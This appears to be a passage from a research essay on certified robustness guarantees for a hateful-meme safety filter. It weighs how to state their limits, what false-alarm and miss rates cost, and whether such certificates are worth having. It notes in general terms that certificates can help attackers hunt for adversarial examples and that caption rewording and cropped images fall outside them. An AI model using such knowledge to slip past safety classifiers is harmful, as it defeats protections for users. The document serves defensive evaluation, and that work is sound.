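One objection to long statements of scope is that few people read them, and some evidence from cryptography supports it. Goldreich thought the random oracle model had done more harm than good because people mistook a sanity check for real security. He wanted the model abolished, or at least presented with a fierce warning. The example of seL4 is more encouraging, since its developers used their list of assumptions to decide what to verify next.

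The full list is for readers such as those developers, evaluators, security testers and the engineers who choose a filter. Including a line for the false-alarm rate makes it much easier for them to notice when the rate is missing. Other readers will see only the headline, so it must include the most important limits. For the joint certificate, an accurate headline might read "On selected hateful memes, the filter's 'unsafe' label withstands three added tokens and an image change of 0.5 in 38% of tests; false alarms not measured." This is short enough for a product page and is unlikely to be mistaken for a promise about jailbreaks in general.

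It is not known whether ordinary users would understand even this. *Position* cites research on differential privacy, a method of releasing statistics while limiting what they reveal about any one person. Studies in that field have begun to examine how explaining the method affects people's confidence in it. Similar studies of certificates would be fairly cheap and could test whether people make better decisions when they see a headline with numbers than when they see the word "certified".

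A fuller statement could also help attackers, who can use certificates to search for adversarial examples. But most of the eleven items describe the system as a whole, so an operator can publish those and keep each input's votes and radius private.

### Whether a narrow guarantee is worth having

A second objection is that a guarantee with so many conditions isn't worth the trouble. Damgård defends loose reductions on the grounds that they still rule out shortcuts around the hard problem, but this defence only partly supports certificates. A reduction covers every efficient attack within its model, whereas the joint certificate covers only small changes to particular memes and doesn't cover an attack that rewrites the caption.

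Unlike testing, though, a certificate covers future attacks within its region. If a meme has a valid certificate for three added tokens and an image change of 0.5, no new attack method can push its true share of unsafe votes below the threshold within those limits. Testers can then focus on rephrased captions and redrawn images. Koblitz and Menezes note that attackers benefit from a proof in the same way, because they learn which attacks not to waste effort on.

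Whether a certificate is worth having depends on the use. A researcher comparing two filters can spend 500 seconds of computing per meme to get a lower limit on robustness that no stronger attack will overturn. A service that screens every upload has to process the noisy copies each time. It also has to accept an unknown number of false alarms and a filter that, because of the noise, misses about 6% of the harmful memes it would otherwise catch. If its attackers mostly crop pictures and reword captions, an uncertified filter that has tested well against those changes is probably the better choice.
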